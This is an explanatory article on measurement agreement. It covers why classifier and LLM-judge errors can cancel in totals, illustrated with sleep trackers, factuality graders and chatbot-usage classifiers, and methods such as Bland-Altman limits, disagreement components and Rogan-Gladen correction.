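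The experts' average weighted kappa with each other was also 0.84. Both figures are weighted kappas, although pooling the experts' scores favours the judge. Huang and colleagues chose similar numbers of formulas from each level the judge had assigned, so the results could differ on the benchmark's natural mix of levels.

Weighted kappa suits the benchmark's main result, which is an average score, because an error of one level changes a formula's score by only 0.25. It is less suited to other claims, such as how many hidden equations a model recovered completely, because each confusion of 0.75 with 1 puts an equation in the wrong group. A developer making that claim needs to report recall and precision for the top level.

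Agreement within one level also has a high baseline. In a sample spread evenly over the four upper levels, a judge that gave every formula 0.5 would be within one level 75 percent of the time. On a three-level scale, a judge that always chose the middle score would always be within one level.

Readers also cannot tell from the 98.5 percent figure whether the judge was too generous or too harsh. If all 43 one-level errors were in the same direction, they would shift the average score in this sample by about eight points on a 100-point scale. On the benchmark, GPT-6 leads GPT-5.5 by 14 points, but Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-5.5 by less than half a point. An evaluator who reports near agreement should therefore also report exact agreement and the mean error.

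### Vague categories

Agreement can also be low with only two labels, if the boundary between them is unclear. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used one LLM judge to decide whether a model's answers to maths problems were correct. That judge's kappa with human grading was 0.88. Other LLM judges assessed a set of categories for the sentences in a model's written reasoning, such as "Applying Known Formulas", and their agreement with people was only 0.45 to 0.52.

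The larger number of categories doesn't fully explain the drop, because one of the taxonomy judges only had to say whether a sentence belonged to a given category. It therefore had two labels, as a judge of right and wrong answers does. Venhoff and colleagues found that the disagreements were concentrated in ambiguous categories, and that kappa rose to 0.80 on well-defined ones. The range of 0.45 to 0.52 combines kappas with correlations, which are not interchangeable, so it gives only a rough idea of the difference.

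The same paper shows how a summary can count partial agreement as agreement. A person named 15 categories without seeing the names an LLM had given them. Eight pairs of names matched exactly, six matched partly and one didn't match. In one case, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" where the LLM had written "Applying Known Formulas". Someone sorting sentences would put different ones in the category depending on which name they used, since many formulas have nothing to do with physics. The appendix gives all three counts, but the main text says that 14 of the 15 categories match a human-written label. That is 93 percent, compared with 53 percent if only exact matches are counted.

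Studies of how people use chatbots depend on such categories. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to sort conversations by topic and found that "Practical Guidance", "Seeking Information" and "Writing" account for nearly 80 percent of them. These are broad groups made from 24 narrower topics, so the claim needs evidence of agreement on the groups. Agreement on the 24 topics would give a safe minimum, since merging topics can't lower agreement. Agreement on the groups wouldn't be enough to support a claim about one of the narrower topics.

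Human labels may be an unreliable standard here. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study, reports that people labelling 149 conversations by topic agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.46.

Two classifiers with the same number of labels can also differ in quality. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked two three-label classifiers against human labels on 194 conversations. The classifier that separated work, coursework and personal use had an accuracy of 88 percent and a kappa of 0.82. The other sorted conversations into "Asking", "Doing" and "Expressing". It identified 78 percent of the conversations that people had labelled "Expressing", but only 35 percent of its own "Expressing" labels matched the human ones.

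Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the classifier's total to the true total, here 0.78/0.35, or about 2.2. The classifier counted more than twice as many "Expressing" conversations as people did. Merging "Expressing" with "Asking" would remove some of these errors from the agreement figure, but a researcher studying self-expression would lose the category they need.

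## Find out why the total matches: errors that cancel

The classifier's total for "Expressing" was too high because it wrongly added far more conversations than it left out. If the two numbers had been equal, the total would have been right despite all the wrong labels. For any category,

measure's total − true total = cases wrongly added − cases wrongly left out.

Cases that the measure correctly puts in a category count in both its total and the true total, so only errors can make the totals differ. The measure's total is therefore right if it makes no errors in that category, or if it wrongly adds as many cases as it misses. When the total is right, recall equals precision, and both are below 100% if errors cancelled.

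The category a device detects worst can even have the most accurate total. *Evaluating the performance of wearable EEG sleep monitoring devices* (Markov, Elgendi and Menon, 2025) collects 43 validation studies of wearable devices that record brain waves. One device, a forehead patch, had 47 percent recall and 47 percent precision for N1, so its N1 total was right even though it missed more than half of the N1 epochs. For N3, its recall was 76 percent but its precision was only 57 percent, so its N3 total was a third too high.

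When a category is rare, a low error rate among the other cases can offset a high rate of misses. Suppose 15 percent of a night is deep sleep and a tracker misses two thirds of it, or 10 percent of the night. Its total for deep sleep will still be right if it mislabels about 12 percent of the rest of the night as deep. Whether the errors cancel depends on the mix of cases, so the total can be wrong on a different set.

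### A night on which every total is right

The confusion matrix below is for an invented night of 1,000 epochs, a little over eight hours.

| | Device: wake | Device: light | Device: deep | Device: REM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: wake | 40 | 45 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Reference: light | 45 | 310 | 90 | 105 | 550 |
| Reference: deep | 5 | 90 | 50 | 5 | 150 |
| Reference: REM | 10 | 105 | 5 | 80 | 200 |
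| Total | 100 | 550 | 150 | 200 | 1,000 |

Each column has the same total as the matching row. The device and the laboratory would both report 450 minutes of sleep, made up of 275 minutes of light sleep, 75 of deep sleep and 100 of REM.

With only sleep and wake labels, the device is right on 40 epochs of wake and 840 of sleep, so agreement is 88 percent. With all four labels, it is right on 40 + 310 + 50 + 80 = 480 epochs, or 48 percent. Both figures are close to those of the Polar watch, which also had an accurate average for total sleep time. Recall is 40 percent for wake, 56 percent for light sleep, 33 percent for deep sleep and 40 percent for REM.

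A device with no sensor would score higher on both agreement figures. It would get 90 percent by labelling every epoch as sleep, or 55 percent on four labels by labelling every epoch as light sleep. But it would report no deep sleep, whereas this device reports exactly the right amount.

Someone can use the device's figure for how much deep sleep they had that night, but they can't use the device to find out when they had it, because two out of three epochs it labels deep aren't deep sleep.

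### A network that matches the average

A developer can produce this kind of cancellation by changing how a model is trained. Song, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Driven sleep staging from actigraphy and heart rate*, trained a neural network called SLAMSS to label epochs as wake, light, deep or REM sleep from wrist movement, heart rate and the time of day. They used recordings from 808 adults with an average age of 69, and kept 100 for the final test. They took heart rate from laboratory electrode recordings and averaged it over each epoch to resemble the coarser data from a watch.

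Only 9 percent of the epochs were deep sleep, while 47 percent were light sleep. A network that never detects deep sleep can therefore still make few errors. According to Song and colleagues, an earlier network by other researchers detected just 4 percent of deep sleep.

Song and colleagues tried two loss functions, the formulas that penalize a network's errors during training. SLAMSS-IF used "inverse frequency" weights, which make errors on rare stages more expensive. If an epoch's true stage is k and the network gives that stage a probability of hₖ, the penalty is

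−wₖ log hₖ, where wₖ = 1 / (share of epochs in stage k).

The penalty for missing a deep epoch is then about five times the penalty for missing a light one, which makes the network more likely to label an epoch "deep" when the data are ambiguous. Suppose the movement and heart rate leave a 20 percent chance that an epoch is deep and an 80 percent chance that it is light. The expected penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities for deep and light are in the ratio of 0.20/0.09 to 0.80/0.47, or 2.2 to 1.7. The network would therefore give "deep" a probability of 57 percent and output that label, even though light sleep is four times as likely.

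SLAMSS-RW used "real-world" weights, which also penalize any probability that the network gives to a wrong stage l:

−uₖ log hₖ − Σ vₖₗ log(1 − hₗ), summed over every stage l other than k.

Here uₖ is the weight on the penalty for missing stage k, and vₖₗ is the weight on the penalty for calling it stage l. If the network raises its probability of "deep" from 0.4 to 0.8 for an epoch that is actually light sleep, the added penalty roughly triples, from 0.51v to 1.61v. Song and colleagues set the weights v by a rule of thumb, using the square root of the two stages' inverse frequencies.

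| | SLAMSS-IF | SLAMSS-RW |
|---|---|---|
| Average deep sleep (polysomnography: 0.60 hours) | 1.16 hours | 0.61 hours |
| Deep epochs found, of about 7,030 | 3,930 (55.9%) | 2,539 (36%) |
| Light epochs labelled deep | 8,763 | 4,860 |
| Mean absolute error in deep sleep per person | 0.83 hours | 0.63 hours |
| Overall agreement on four labels | 70% | 72% |

SLAMSS-IF overestimated deep sleep by 93 percent. SLAMSS-RW matched the average almost exactly, but it found about 1,400 fewer deep epochs.

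Song and colleagues prefer SLAMSS-RW because they think a sleep-staging model's clinical value depends on how accurately it measures quantities such as time in deep sleep. They point to evidence that a loss of deep sleep may be an early sign of Alzheimer's disease and hope routine monitoring could identify people at risk. A network whose estimate is nearly twice the true amount could hide such a loss.

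Their reason is a good one for estimating a group's average, but identifying people at risk requires accurate figures for individuals. SLAMSS-RW's mean absolute error was 0.63 hours, which is larger than the average amount of deep sleep, 0.60 hours. Reporting 0.60 hours for everyone, without using the network, would have given a mean absolute error of no more than about 0.60 hours. This is because the standard deviation of the true values was also 0.60 hours, and the average distance from the mean can never exceed the standard deviation.

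### Limits of agreement

Some people's errors will be much larger than the mean absolute error. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, recommend also reporting "limits of agreement", the range that should contain about 95 percent of the errors. To find these limits, researchers subtract the reference value from the measured value for each person, then calculate the mean d and standard deviation s of these differences. The limits are d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s.

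Bland and Altman illustrate the method with two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out, tested on 17 people. Most of the readings were several hundred litres a minute. The average difference between the meters was only −2.1 litres a minute, and the correlation was 0.94. But the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, so the limits of agreement, calculated as the average plus or minus two standard deviations (rounded from 1.96), were −79.7 and +75.5. Bland and Altman considered differences that large unacceptable for clinical use.

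They advise researchers to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. They also warn that the limits are only estimates, with a standard error of about √(3s²/n) for n people. In their example, the lower limit could plausibly be anywhere from −114 to −45 litres a minute.

The matrix for the invented night gives only one error in deep sleep, which is zero, so it has no limits of agreement. But the same matrix could also be the average of several nights. Here are two devices that each leave out an average of 100 deep epochs a night and wrongly add 100, as in the matrix:

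| Night | Device A: left out | Device A: added | Error | Device B: left out | Device B: added | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 104 | +4 min | 40 | 160 | +60 min |
| 2 | 104 | 96 | −4 min | 160 | 40 | −60 min |
| 3 | 98 | 102 | +2 min | 70 | 130 | +30 min |
| 4 | 102 | 98 | −2 min | 130 | 70 | −30 min |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 min | 100 | 100 | 0 min |
| Average | 100 | 100 | 0 min | 100 | 100 | 0 min |

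Device A's errors cancel within each night, and its limits of agreement are about 6 minutes either way. Device B's errors cancel only across nights, and its limits are about 93 minutes either way, more than the average 75 minutes of deep sleep. Both have a mean error of zero, and their confusion matrices could be identical if a researcher pooled all the epochs.

Real devices can resemble device B. In *About the Accuracy and Problems of Consumer Devices*, a sleep app underestimated time in bed by an average of 5 minutes but could be wrong by an hour or more in a single case.

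Song and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of the absolute errors, which is enough to estimate the limits of agreement for SLAMSS-RW. The average squared error is 0.63² + 0.65² = 0.82, so the standard deviation of the errors is about 0.91 hours and the limits are roughly 1.8 hours either way. They are approximate because deep sleep time can't fall below zero and the errors are probably skewed.

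The published figures also imply how closely the network's estimates followed the differences between people. If r is the correlation between the network's estimates and the true values,

variance of errors = (network's SD)² + (true SD)² − 2r × (network's SD) × (true SD).

With standard deviations of 0.69 hours for the network and 0.60 for polysomnography, r is about 0.02. The table repeats these calculations for two of the paper's other results, one from a separate study of older men and one for non-REM sleep (light and deep together) from a version of the network with three labels. The calculations in the table assume that all the published spreads are standard deviations over the same people.

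| Quantity | True average | Network's average | Mean absolute error | Limits of agreement | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sleep, main group | 0.60 h | 0.61 h | 0.63 h | −1.8 to +1.8 h | 0.02 |
| Deep sleep, older men | 0.55 h | 0.53 h | 0.40 h | −1.2 to +1.2 h | 0.53 |
| Non-REM sleep, main group | 4.99 h | 4.98 h | 0.73 h | −1.9 to +1.9 h | 0.62 |

All three averages are within about a minute of the true value. But in the main group, the network's figure for deep sleep barely showed who had more of it and who had less. It was much more informative for the older men, so the failure isn't inherent in the method.

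SLAMSS-RW's smaller errors for individuals also come mostly from removing a constant error. SLAMSS-IF overestimated deep sleep by an average of 0.56 hours. Subtracting that amount from everyone's result would leave errors with a standard deviation of 0.97 hours, not much more than SLAMSS-RW's 0.91.

Errors can also cancel between people. A tracker that gives everyone a fairly average figure will overestimate low values and underestimate high ones, which is called proportional bias. To detect it, Bland and Altman plot the difference between each person's two measurements against their average. *Accuracy of 11 Wearable, Nearable, and Airable Consumer Sleep Trackers* identifies only the Oura ring and the SleepRoutine app as free of proportional bias on every sleep measure tested. This bias is worst for people with unusual sleep, who may have the most reason to track their sleep.

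A single pair of limits is misleading when errors change with the size of the measurement, so Miller and colleagues adjusted their limits in such cases. This showed that Polar's total sleep time was much less reliable for poor sleepers than for good ones.

### Quantity and allocation disagreement

Limits of agreement describe errors in quantities such as minutes. For labels, Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, recommend splitting disagreement into two parts. They work with maps in which a computer gives every pixel a category such as forest or farmland. Quantity disagreement comes from wrong totals, and the rest, called allocation disagreement, comes from putting labels on the wrong pixels.

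For each category j, let aⱼ be the number of cases wrongly added and oⱼ the number wrongly left out. With N cases in all,

quantity disagreement = Σ|aⱼ − oⱼ| / 2N

allocation disagreement = Σ min(aⱼ, oⱼ) / N.

The two add up to the share of cases with a wrong label. The first formula divides by two because each surplus label in one category leaves another category one short.

In the matrix for the invented night, the device wrongly labels 60 epochs as wake and misses 60 epochs that were wake. It makes 240 errors in each direction for light sleep, 100 for deep sleep and 120 for REM. Quantity disagreement is therefore zero, and allocation disagreement is (60 + 240 + 100 + 120) / 1,000, or 52 percent.

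Allocation disagreement has two components, which R Documentation's *diffMetrics* calls exchange and shift. In an exchange, for example, the device labels some light epochs as deep and an equal number of deep epochs as light. All the errors in the matrix are exchanges, and three quarters of them are between light sleep and either deep sleep or REM. In a shift, the errors form a cycle. If a device labelled 90 light epochs as deep, 90 deep epochs as REM and 90 REM epochs as light, all three totals would be right without an exchange between any two stages. The distinction can help a developer find the cause, since a large exchange suggests that the device has trouble telling two stages apart.

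The same split shows how changing the loss function affected Song and colleagues' results. This table treats every epoch as deep or not deep. Its additions include only light epochs, not the smaller number of wake and REM epochs that the networks also labelled deep.

| Number of epochs | SLAMSS-IF | SLAMSS-RW |
|---|---|---|
| Deep epochs left out | 3,100 | 4,491 |
| Light epochs wrongly added | 8,763 | 4,860 |
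| Quantity disagreement | 5,663 | 369 |
| Allocation disagreement | 6,200 | 8,982 |
| All wrong labels | 11,863 | 9,351 |

SLAMSS-RW made about a fifth fewer errors in total and almost eliminated quantity disagreement, but its allocation disagreement was 45 percent higher. Its average is accurate because the 4,860 light epochs it counted as deep roughly offset the 4,491 deep epochs it missed.

Whether errors that cancel are acceptable depends on the claim. In *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics*, Pontius compares two maps with a reference. One of the two maps has only allocation disagreement, and he calls it "perfect" for anyone who wants only to estimate the quantity.

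Pontius and Millones consider kappa useless or misleading for checking maps and want to replace it with the two kinds of disagreement. Kappa combines both kinds in one number. For the invented night it is 0.17, from which a reader could correctly infer that the labels are poor, but not that every total is right. According to *A Call to Interpret Disagreement Components during Classification Assessment*, only half of 200 articles that cited *Death to Kappa* followed its advice to stop using kappa.

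There is still a case for reporting kappa as well, because an allocation disagreement of 52 percent is hard to interpret without a baseline. A device that assigned the right number of each label at random would have an expected allocation disagreement of 62.5 percent on this night, only slightly worse than the device in the example. Whenever all the totals match, kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed allocation disagreement to the one expected from random labelling, which here is 1 − 0.52/0.625, or 0.17.

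### Automated fact-checkers in 2023

Automated graders can also get a total right because their errors cancel. *FActScore* (2023), by Min and colleagues, measured the factual accuracy of short biographies written by three AI systems, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. People split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. By the human labels, it was 42.5 percent for InstructGPT, 58.3 percent for ChatGPT and 71.5 percent for PerplexityAI.

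Checking one biography by hand cost about four dollars, so Min and colleagues also built automated graders, including these three:

- Llama with retrieval: a small Llama model reads relevant passages from Wikipedia and decides whether each fact is true.
- Llama with a word check: a second method also estimates how likely each word of the fact is, and the grader accepts the fact only if both methods do.
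- ChatGPT with retrieval: ChatGPT reads the passages and decides.

They compared each grader with people by the error in the total score and by the F1 score for finding unsupported facts. F1 combines recall and precision as 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision). Each cell below gives the error in percentage points, then F1.

| Grader | Graded: InstructGPT | Graded: ChatGPT | Graded: PerplexityAI |
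|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with retrieval | +14.1 / 78.7 | +17.1 / 61.9 | +0.1 / 51.1 |
| Llama with a word check | −1.4 / 83.2 | +0.4 / 70.5 | −9.9 / 53.3 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | +5.1 / 87.5 | +6.8 / 80.2 | +0.8 / 65.8 |

ChatGPT was the best at judging single facts from all three systems, but it never had the most accurate total. Llama with a word check had the most accurate totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. For PerplexityAI, Llama with retrieval had the most accurate total but the lowest F1.

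Min and colleagues explain that most of ChatGPT's errors as a grader were in the same direction. It tended to accept unsupported facts, so its totals were too high. The errors of Llama with a word check were more balanced.

The figures for the biographies that ChatGPT wrote show how large this effect was. Working back from the totals and F1 scores gives these approximate results for every 100 facts:

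| Per 100 facts | Llama with a word check | ChatGPT with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts accepted | 12 | 11 |
| Supported facts rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong verdicts | 24 | 15 |
| Error in the total | about 0 | +7 |

ChatGPT made fewer errors of both kinds. Its total was less accurate only because it rejected too few supported facts to offset the unsupported ones it accepted. A developer who wanted to remove false statements from the biographies should have chosen ChatGPT, while one who only wanted the score could have chosen Llama with a word check.

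The errors didn't cancel for every system. Llama with retrieval greatly overestimated InstructGPT and ChatGPT but scored PerplexityAI almost exactly right. Adding the word check made the grader stricter, which corrected the overestimates but put PerplexityAI's score almost ten points too low. The stricter grader still ranked the three systems correctly, but it measured PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT as 2.9 points instead of 13.2. Without the check, Llama ranked ChatGPT first because it overestimated ChatGPT's score by 17 points.

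Min and colleagues recommend scoring a new system with two graders, Llama with a word check and ChatGPT with retrieval, and reporting how well their scores correlate. Across 12 language models and a set of human-written biographies, the correlation was 0.99. That is reassuring for rankings, but two graders can have highly correlated totals and still disagree about many individual facts.

### Newer factuality graders

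The graders from 2023 are long out of date, but the score is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, also divides the number of supported facts by the number of all facts, and notes that this gives every fact equal weight. If a grader accepts a false claim that someone went to prison and rejects a correct birthplace, the two errors cancel in the score, although the first is much more serious.

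The score also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact. Min and colleagues' own data didn't fully meet this condition. They re-examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that people had labelled unsupported and found that 10 percent of the labels were mistakes and another 17 percent concerned subjective statements.

Some newer evaluations of factuality report agreement on single answers, so readers can see how many errors cancel. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the LLM judge disagreed with people on at most a tenth of each model's responses, and its errors in the totals were much smaller. With two labels, the error in the total is the quantity disagreement. Most of that judge's errors therefore cancelled too, but there were far fewer of them than in 2023.

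## Test the measure on a different mix of cases, and correct the total

Errors that cancel on one set of cases may not cancel on another, even if the measure is just as good at recognising each category. The formula for the share of comments an LLM judge would mark valid explains why, and it applies to any measure with two labels. If s is the true share of a category, R₁ is the measure's recall for it and R₀ is its recall for all other cases, the reported share is

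p = R₁ × s + (1 − R₀) × (1 − s).

The errors cancel when the share wrongly added, (1 − R₀)(1 − s), equals the share left out, (1 − R₁)s. For an imperfect measure, this happens at only one mix:

s* = (1 − R₀) / ((1 − R₀) + (1 − R₁)).

At any other mix, the error is (2 − R₀ − R₁) × (s* − s), as Lee and colleagues show for LLM judges. The measure overestimates the true share when it is below s* and underestimates it when it is above.

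The invented tracker from the eight-hour night, which recalls 95 percent of sleep and 40 percent of wake, has its zero at 0.60/0.65, or 92.3 percent asleep. This table shows its results for people who spend eight hours in bed:

| Truly asleep | Tracker reports | Error in total sleep time | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.3% | −8 min | 92% |
| 92.3% | 92.3% | 0 min | 91% |
| 90% | 91.5% | +7 min | 90% |
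| 80% | 88% | +38 min | 84% |
| 60% | 81% | +101 min | 73% |

A validation study of healthy sleepers would find this tracker's total sleep time nearly perfect. The same tracker would overestimate the total by 101 minutes for someone who lay awake for more than three of the eight hours.

Anyone who knows the two recalls can calculate such a table without new data, but the table is reliable only if the recalls stay the same. To check whether they do, researchers need labelled cases from a different source, such as poor sleepers for a tracker or weaker models for a judge.

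### Trackers on good and bad sleepers

In *Validation of sleep measurement in a multisensor consumer grade wearable device*, Kanady, Ruoff and colleagues (2020) tested the Basis B1 watch on 18 healthy young adults over 40 nights. The watch correctly identified 98.9 percent of sleep but 8.1 percent of wake. The participants slept for 91.7 percent of their time in bed, so these rates would give an overall agreement of about 91 percent, slightly less than labelling every epoch as sleep would.

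The study reports an "accuracy" of only 54.2 percent. This figure is the area under a curve, which for two labels equals balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls. The 91 percent figure is for the same watch on the same nights.

The watch overestimated total sleep time by an average of 15 minutes, but the formula predicts an overestimate of about 31 minutes from the published recalls. One possible reason is that Kanady and colleagues estimated the recalls with a statistical model that allows for differences between nights. The 8.1 percent may then describe a typical night, while the formula requires the recall calculated from all epochs pooled together.

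The older adults in the study by Panesar and colleagues were asleep for only about 55 percent of the recorded minutes. Most of the scoring rules gave the wrong total sleep time on average. The Cole-Kripke rule and two others overestimated it, and a 2010 rule by Kripke underestimated it.

The rule from Philips comes with three thresholds for wake. The low threshold underestimated sleep, the high one overestimated it, and the medium one overestimated it by only 1.3 minutes on average. Raising the threshold increases recall of sleep and reduces recall of wake, which changes the mix of sleep and wake at which the errors cancel. The medium threshold happened to suit this group, but its limits of agreement still ran from 89 minutes too low to 91 minutes too high.

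All the rules estimated sleep efficiency less accurately for people who slept for less of their time in bed. The formula predicts this and helps explain why Polar's total was least reliable for poor sleepers. *Estimating sleep duration* also found that time awake before and after falling asleep predicted how accurate actigraphy was. But in the regressions by Panesar and colleagues, sleep efficiency explained at most 21 percent of the variation in the errors. Much of the rest may come from recalls that differ from person to person.

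### Recall can change with the cases

Kanady and colleagues warn that their figures would probably change over a full day, when people are mostly awake. The recalls themselves would have to change, because the watch's 8.1 percent recall of wake applies to people lying awake in bed, whereas during the day people walk about, and movement is easy to detect. If the recall stayed at 8.1 percent all day, the formula would give someone who slept for 7.5 hours a total of 22.6 hours of sleep.

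Delaney, Litton and colleagues (2021), in *The feasibility and reliability of actigraphy to monitor sleep*, measured both recalls in intensive care, where patients sleep at all hours. They aimed to record 24 hours per patient with actigraphy and polysomnography, and had usable data from 46 patients. The last two columns are calculated from the recalls:

| Patients and time of day | Recall of sleep | Recall of wake | Error is zero at | Reported if truly asleep half the time |
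|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator, night | 89.7% | 32.3% | 87% asleep | 79% |
| On a ventilator, day | 80.0% | 60.9% | 66% asleep | 60% |
| No ventilator, night | 73.5% | 62.3% | 59% asleep | 56% |
| No ventilator, day | 41.4% | 90.2% | 14% asleep | 26% |

Patients on ventilators move little even when awake, so the actigraph often scores their wakefulness as sleep. Patients who breathe unaided move more, and when a nurse repositions a sleeping patient, the device can also score that movement as wake. The same device with the same threshold could therefore overestimate sleep by 29 points in one group and underestimate it by 24 in the other, even if both groups slept the same amount.

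The paper's abstract says that actigraphy underestimated sleep, but its results give an overestimate of 46 minutes. The overall recalls, agreement and kappa are consistent only if the patients were asleep for about 63 percent of the epochs and the actigraph scored about 50 percent as sleep, which supports the abstract. The average sleep and wake times add up to 771 minutes for polysomnography and 801 for actigraphy, so the two sets of averages can't cover exactly the same recordings. The differences in recall between groups come from the epoch comparison and don't depend on those averages.

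### A judge on strong and weak models

An LLM judge with recalls of 96 percent for correct answers and 25 percent for incorrect ones, much like the typical judge in *Beyond Consensus*, has its zero at 94.9 percent correct:

| Truly correct | Judge reports | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| 90% | 94% | +4 points |
| 80% | 92% | +12 points |
| 60% | 88% | +28 points |
| 30% | 81% | +51 points |

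A developer who validated this judge on a strong model could find a mean error of zero. If the developer then used the judge on a small model that got 60 percent of the answers right, they would report 88 percent.

Differences between models shrink too. If the recalls are the same for models A and B, then

p(A) − p(B) = (R₁ + R₀ − 1) × (s(A) − s(B)).

For this judge the factor is 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, so a true difference of 35 points becomes about 7. A model that got everything wrong would still score 75 percent, and a perfect one would score 96. Statisticians call the factor Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for one that gives the same mix of labels to right and wrong answers. If J is negative, the measure ranks the models in reverse.

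Multiplying the differences between models by a small positive factor doesn't change the models' order, but evaluators need more cases to detect that order. Distinguishing a model that is 60 percent correct from one that is 80 percent correct takes about ten times as many responses with this judge as with perfect labels, because the difference between their scores shrinks much more than the random variation does.

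The tracker in the first table has a factor of 0.35. If a treatment raised someone's sleep from 60 to 80 percent of an eight-hour night, they would gain 96 minutes, but the tracker would show only 34. A doctor might conclude that the treatment had done little.

### Correct the reported share

The share formula can also be written as

p = (R₁ + R₀ − 1) × s + (1 − R₀).

Subtracting the share that the measure would report if the category were absent, 1 − R₀, and dividing by the factor gives the true share:

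s = (p + R₀ − 1) / (R₁ + R₀ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The correction gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.126 / 0.21, or 60 percent, for the model that the judge scored at 87.6 percent. It gives 0.21 / 0.35, also 60 percent, for the tracker that reported 81 percent sleep.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction on a judge that decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. In a labelled sample, the judge found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, giving recalls of 87.1 and 96.8 percent. If it called 10 percent of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8.1 percent. If it called fewer than 3.2 percent similar, the correction would give a negative share, which the study replaces with zero. The study states its main assumption, that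 the recalls measured in the sample hold for all 65,704 pairs.

With more than two categories, the full confusion matrix replaces the two recalls. Lee and colleagues describe this extension, and another for judges whose recalls depend on something measurable, such as response length. For length, evaluators estimate the recalls for short and long responses separately, correct each group and combine the results. The same approach would suit the intensive-care patients, with separate recalls for those on ventilators.

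### How certain the corrected share is

Evaluators only have estimates of the recalls, and dividing by a small factor magnifies any error in them. Suppose the judge marks n responses, and people have separately labelled m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect ones to estimate its recalls. The variance of the corrected share is then approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² × R₀(1 − R₀)/m₀ + s² × R₁(1 − R₁)/m₁] / (R₁ + R₀ − 1)².

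The first term comes from the limited number of judged responses, and the other two from the limited number of human labels. Suppose the judge with recalls of 96 and 25 percent marks 1,000 responses, and people label another 200, 120 as correct and 80 as incorrect. The numerator is about 0.00060, and its square root is 2.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.21 raises that to 11.7 points, so the 95 percent interval around the corrected 60 percent runs from about 37 to 83 percent. Judging more responses would barely narrow the interval, because more than four fifths of the variance comes from the human-labelled sample.

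Lee and colleagues build their intervals from this formula, with small adjustments for limited samples. In simulations with recalls of 90 and 70 percent, the intervals contained the true share about 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected share almost never contained it, except near the mix where the errors cancel.

They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers for six models. The judge's win rates were wrong for all six, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. But the 95 percent intervals for the corrected win rates were 18 to 27 points wide, often too wide to tell two similar models apart.

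The choice of responses to label can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot sample, for example ten correct and ten incorrect responses, to get rough recalls. The rest of the labels should then bring the sample close to

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − R₀) / (1 − R₁)).

For a judge with recalls of 96 and 90 percent and a model that is 90 percent correct, the rule divides 200 labels into 163 correct responses and 37 incorrect ones. With a very large judged set, this makes the interval about 18 percent narrower than using 100 of each. Most of the labels go to correct responses because a small error in estimating the judge's recall on them affects 90 percent of the cases. To measure how well the judge catches mistakes, an evaluator would need more labels on incorrect responses.

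The rule assumes that both recalls are close to 100 percent, and it can make the estimate less precise when they aren't. For the judge with recalls of 96 and 25 percent and a model that is 60 percent correct, the rule assigns 76 of the 200 labels to incorrect responses. Directly minimising the variance assigns them 119, and even an equal split gives a lower variance than the rule.

### Use the human labels directly

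The 200 human labels also provide an estimate without the judge. If people labelled a random sample of 200 responses and found 60 percent correct, the 95 percent interval would be 6.8 points either way, far narrower than the interval for the judge's corrected total. Correcting a poor judge's total can therefore give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged responses. If the judge's two recalls are equal, they must exceed about 85 percent even in the best case, when half of the responses are correct. At 90 percent, the judge helps only if between 17 and 83 percent of the responses are correct. They estimated the recalls of several judges on Chatbot Arena and found none good enough, although stronger judges came closer.

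Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, combines the judge's labels with the human ones in a different way. It takes the share that the judge reports on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled sample:

s = p − (judge's share in the sample − human share in the sample).

If the judge marks 87.6 percent of the sample correct and people mark 60 percent correct, the method subtracts the judge's 27.6-point error from the share it marks correct in the large set. The method never divides by a small factor, so a poor judge harms the estimate much less. A tuned version also gives the judge's labels less weight when they carry little information.

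*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically and in simulations. The results below come from its variance formulas and assume a model that is correct 60 percent of the time, 1,000 judged responses, and another 200 randomly chosen responses that people labelled.

| Method | Judge with recalls of 96% and 25% | Judge with recalls of 96% and 90% |
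|---|---|---|
| Judge's share, uncorrected | 27.6 points too high | 1.6 points too high |
| Human labels only | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±23 points | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.2 points | ±4.6 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 points | ±4.2 points |

The poor judge adds almost nothing to the human labels under any method. The better judge narrows the interval from 6.8 points to 4.2, which would otherwise require more than 500 human labels. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction in large samples, if the labelled and judged responses come from the same mix.

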